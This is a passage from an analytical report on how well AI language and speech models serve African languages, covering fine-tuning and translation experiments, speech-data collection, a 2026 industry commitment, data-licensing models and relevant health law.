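The most useful experiment tested a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which had been left out of the training. Its average score in these five languages was 32.3 before training on the 20 other African languages and 32.0 after. When the team added text in 30 more languages, including these five, the average rose to 48.6, and scores in the original 20 did not fall. For the nurse in rural Ghana, this means that training a model on Swahili and Yoruba is unlikely to improve its Twi, but that adding even a modest amount of Twi text would. Konkomba is unlikely to benefit much because it has hardly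 any text to add.

### Translated tests and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less material than continued pre-training, often a few hundred questions with answers. For *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues had people translate about a million words of test questions into Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Northern Sotho, Shona, Southern Sotho, Tswana and Tsonga. The translation and checking cost about $40,000.

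The tests include 688 medical questions from the clinical knowledge, college medicine and virology sections of the American exam MMLU. On clinical knowledge, GPT-4o scored 89.8% in English and averaged 70.6% in 11 African languages (the eight plus Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu). It scored 87.2% in Afrikaans and 40.0% in Bambara.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) on the college medicine questions in one language at a time. The largest average gain, 17.4 points, was on clinical knowledge questions in the same language as the training. Across all combinations of training and test questions, the average gain was 5.6 points, or 2.9 when the test was in a different language from the training.

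Two hundred exam questions are too few to teach a model much medicine, but they may have taught it how to answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 scored between 50.4% and 50.8% in ten of the languages on a test with two options per question, as if it nearly always picked the same option. Even after the gain from fine-tuning, its clinical knowledge score would be about 58%, well below GPT-4o's score without fine-tuning.

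In the study, two speakers of each language judged whether each translated puzzle would sound strange or disrespectful in conversation. The team did not adjust any questions, despite the phrase "cultural adjustments" in the study's title. GPT-4o scored an average of 3.0 points higher on the puzzles that sounded normal, after allowing for the same difference in English. However, the raters agreed very little about which puzzles sounded normal. The result supports writing test questions locally, but it doesn't show that adapting the training material improves a model.

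### Answering through English

Translating a question into English, answering it there and translating the answer back requires no new training. Suppose a model is right in English with probability $A_E$ and in Hausa with probability $A_H$, and a share $q$ of exchanges survive both translations intact. If every damaged exchange ends in a wrong answer, the detour is worthwhile when:

$$q \cdot A_E > A_H$$

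If a hypothetical small model is right 90% of the time in English and 50% in Hausa, translating into English helps when it preserves the meaning of more than 56% of exchanges. For a frontier model at 95% and 92%, translation would have to preserve nearly 97%. Measured results follow the same pattern. In the extended version of *Bridging the Gap* (2024), translating the questions back into English usually raised the scores of models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, by 20 to 30 points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly gained less than 10 points, and sometimes did better with the original African-language questions.

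In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, on Global-MMLU's exam questions.

| Language | Answered directly | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% |

The paper attributes the Korean result to a shortage of Korean in the training data. That is hard to believe, because the model scored twice as high in Sinhala, which has far less text online. A fault in the prompt or the marking is more likely, and the same fault may have lowered the direct score in Yoruba.

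Exam results also overstate how well translating through English works for patients. The exam questions were written in English, so translating them back into English largely restores the original wording, and multiple-choice answers do not need to be translated. A patient's question was not originally in English, and the reply must be translated into Hausa, which is harder than translating from it.

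*NaijaFacts* (2026) tests whether models' errors come from difficulty writing answers in Nigerian languages. Eight models were asked questions about Nigeria in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba and answered either in the same language or in English. Switching to English changed accuracy by −0.9 points in Hausa, −0.2 in Igbo and +1.9 in Yoruba, so the models' trouble with short answers was not in writing them. The paper concludes that the models did not know the facts, but they may have misunderstood the questions, which were never put to them in English.

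In less-resourced languages, the first translation can lose the patient's meaning. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples from Nigerian Fulfulde. Google's Gemini translated a question about shortness of breath as "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" and a complaint of chest pain as an aching heart, which an English-speaking doctor could take for grief.

A model could also learn when to use a translator. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, rewarded small models for correct answers, with a bonus for calling a translator when it was likely to help and a penalty when it was not. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.4 points higher on average than one trained similarly without a translator. It called the translator mostly for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training. However,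 the translator in these tests was GPT-4.1. A clinic with access to GPT-4.1 could ask it the question directly, and one without access would have to rely on a weaker translator.

Kang and Kim also found that when models misinterpreted a question, their reasoning often included doubts, but their final answer was confident. Telling the patient about those doubts would be an easy improvement.

### Recording more speech

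African Next Voices, a project with Gates Foundation funding, has recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in African languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on its speech recogniser, reports that the project is led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria, and that it eventually aims to collect tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 languages.

The South African part has 3,000 hours of recordings in seven languages. For *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) paid people to read prompts aloud and to talk freely on subjects that included health and farming. Training on these recordings reduced the word error rate of a version of the speech recogniser Whisper in Tswana from 223% to 13%.

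The variety of the recordings seems to matter as well as the quantity. A recogniser trained on an older South African collection of read speech had an error rate of 14% on that collection but 71% on the new one. A recogniser trained on the new collection had error rates of 24% and 29%, respectively. People aged 60 or over made only about 0.4% of the new recordings, which is a serious gap for a health service.

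In Mali, the project instead chose to limit the range of accents it recorded to make training easier. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes 612 hours of Bambara speech, of which about 423 remained after processing. The 512 speakers came from the capital and four other places in the south, so models trained on these recordings may work badly for people from other regions.

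How many hours are enough? CLEAR Global combined results from several teams and estimated that each doubling of the recordings cuts the word error rate by 19.2%:

$$\text{WER}(2D) \approx 0.808 \cdot \text{WER}(D)$$

At that rate, halving the errors takes about 9.5 times as much speech. CLEAR Global calls the estimate illustrative, since it rests on few languages. It predicts a fall of 39% between 50 and 250 hours, which can be compared with Marivate and colleagues' results:

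| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsonga | 24.6% | 17.4% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Xhosa | 39.6% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 39% |
| Zulu | 31.7% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 28% |
| Venda | 17.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 21% |

The prediction is roughly right on average but poor for individual languages. Results for Venda seem to stop improving after 150 hours of speech, but the Venda training set has only about 214 hours, so the last run can't have used the full 250. The runs with more speech also trained for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

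Bad transcripts can waste a large collection of recordings. CLEAR Global reports an error rate below 10% in Swahili with 200 hours of recordings, but 25% in Kikuyu with about 140 hours, probably because some recordings had missing or inconsistent transcripts. With 120 hours of noisy Fulani data, the better of two systems got 40% of words wrong.

Artificial speech improved recognition by only around 6% in Dholuo and Chichewa, which are among the languages where people most need it, and the systems were still too inaccurate for practical use. CLEAR Global concludes that current data and investment are unlikely to be enough for most of Africa's languages.

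### The commitment to 3.4 billion people

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI now serves poorly to use it in their own language and voice. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and several African groups, among them Masakhane, a network of language researchers, and the South African company Lelapa AI. They plan to build shared data under open licences, turn the data into working tools, measure progress, and protect privacy and consent.

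The Gates Foundation's announcement, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), defers decisions on the coalition's structure, governance and programme of work to the coming year. It includes no list of languages, no budget and no penalty for failure. It also sets no standard for being "able to use" AI, and a loose enough standard would have counted Hausa speakers as able to use Whisper when nearly every word of its Hausa transcripts was wrong.

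A target counted in people also favours large languages, because the coalition could make most of its progress in a few dozen of them without improving anything for Konkomba speakers. This corresponds to a tau close to 1 in Blasi and colleagues' formula, where languages are weighted almost in proportion to their number of speakers.

The Gates Foundation's joint statement *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* says that the obstacle is no longer technology but a decision to act. The experiments with Twi and Wolof partly support this claim, since adding text worked. But nobody has yet shown an affordable method that works for languages with almost no text or recordings.

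### Open data or community control

The signatories want non-proprietary data to be open to every builder. In the same statement, they promise local ownership and "data sovereignty", meaning that communities decide what happens to their data. These aims conflict when a community wants to refuse a particular builder, and the statement does not specify which takes priority.

Sofia Olofsson, who works on AI governance at the United Nations, argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (2026) that more data and higher scores do not amount to inclusion. She wrote the article in a personal capacity and published it in April, five months before the commitment. She objects that outsiders usually decide how to collect and label data in a language and what counts as a working system. She thinks communities should have the power to make these decisions, not just be consulted.

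Such authority would not guarantee accuracy, since a community could control all its recordings and still have a speech recogniser that transcribes symptoms incorrectly. Hausa is spoken in several countries, and it is unclear who could decide for all its speakers. The two camps also overlap, because Olofsson cites Masakhane as a model of community control and Masakhane signed the commitment.

Marivate and colleagues released the South African recordings under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source. The team added a statement against uses such as voice cloning, but the licence permits these uses, so compliance probably depends on goodwill. They chose an open licence while admitting that openness can undermine community ownership.

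Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, offer an alternative, which they tried on a set of Xhosa recordings:

1. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, and must share adaptations on the same terms.
2. A company that wants to use it commercially must ask for a separate licence and pay a fee.
3. African companies pay nothing. A company counts as African if it has its registration and headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.
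4. The fees pay for more recordings in Xhosa or, by agreement, another African language, which gives paid work to speakers.

The Nwulite Obodo licence works on a similar principle. According to Marivate and colleagues, it sets different terms for users in Africa or other developing countries and for those elsewhere, and requires users to share adaptations within the region. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of terms in South African languages, uses the licence to make outside companies reinvest some of what they earn. The licence also covers a Tswana corpus described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which researchers may use freely but companies may use only if they make an arrangement with its creators. The Ghanaian group behind *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) likewise decides commercial requests case by case for its collections in Twi, Ewe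 and other languages.

Restrictions like these may leave speakers of a language with a worse model, because a developer who trains one model on thousands of datasets may skip any that require negotiation. A foreign charity with a health chatbot might also be unsure whether its use is commercial. The restrictions are also hard to enforce because companies rarely disclose their training data.

The income may also be small. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand their 10 hours of Xhosa recordings to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of the first recordings and grows by 20% each quarter. Over 12 months, that revenue would total about 16% of the original cost and pay for fewer than two more hours at the same price. Reaching 893 hours would require far more paying customers than those assumptions imply.

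But openness can also prevent data from being released. Rajab and colleagues describe a Namibian project that produced over 5,000 translated sentences in Oshindonga but could not release them because it lacked a licence that would benefit the people who made them. Without a restrictive licence, such a group may not release its data at all. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Comparing the 10 hours under Esethu with the 3,000 open hours would not settle the question, because the open project had far more money.

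### What the law requires

Olofsson looked for rules on language performance in the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and found none. She concludes that no major jurisdiction has a mechanism to stop a high-risk system that works reliably in one language and unreliably in others. That may be slightly too strong, because the EU Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that represent the people the system is for. A regulator could read this as covering language, though the Act does not require equal performance.

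Her survey leaves out health law, which comes closer. South Africa's National Health Act of 2003 requires health workers to inform patients, "where possible", in a language they understand. In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act required health providers with federal funding to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical text. Both put the duty on the provider, whatever software it uses, and neither sets a minimum accuracy for the software or requires a comparison of its performance across languages.

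Without a new law, a health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot until the company reports how often the chatbot's answers are wrong in each language patients will use, as judged by clinicians who speak that language. The ministry could also specify in the purchase contract who keeps the recordings if the company leaves.
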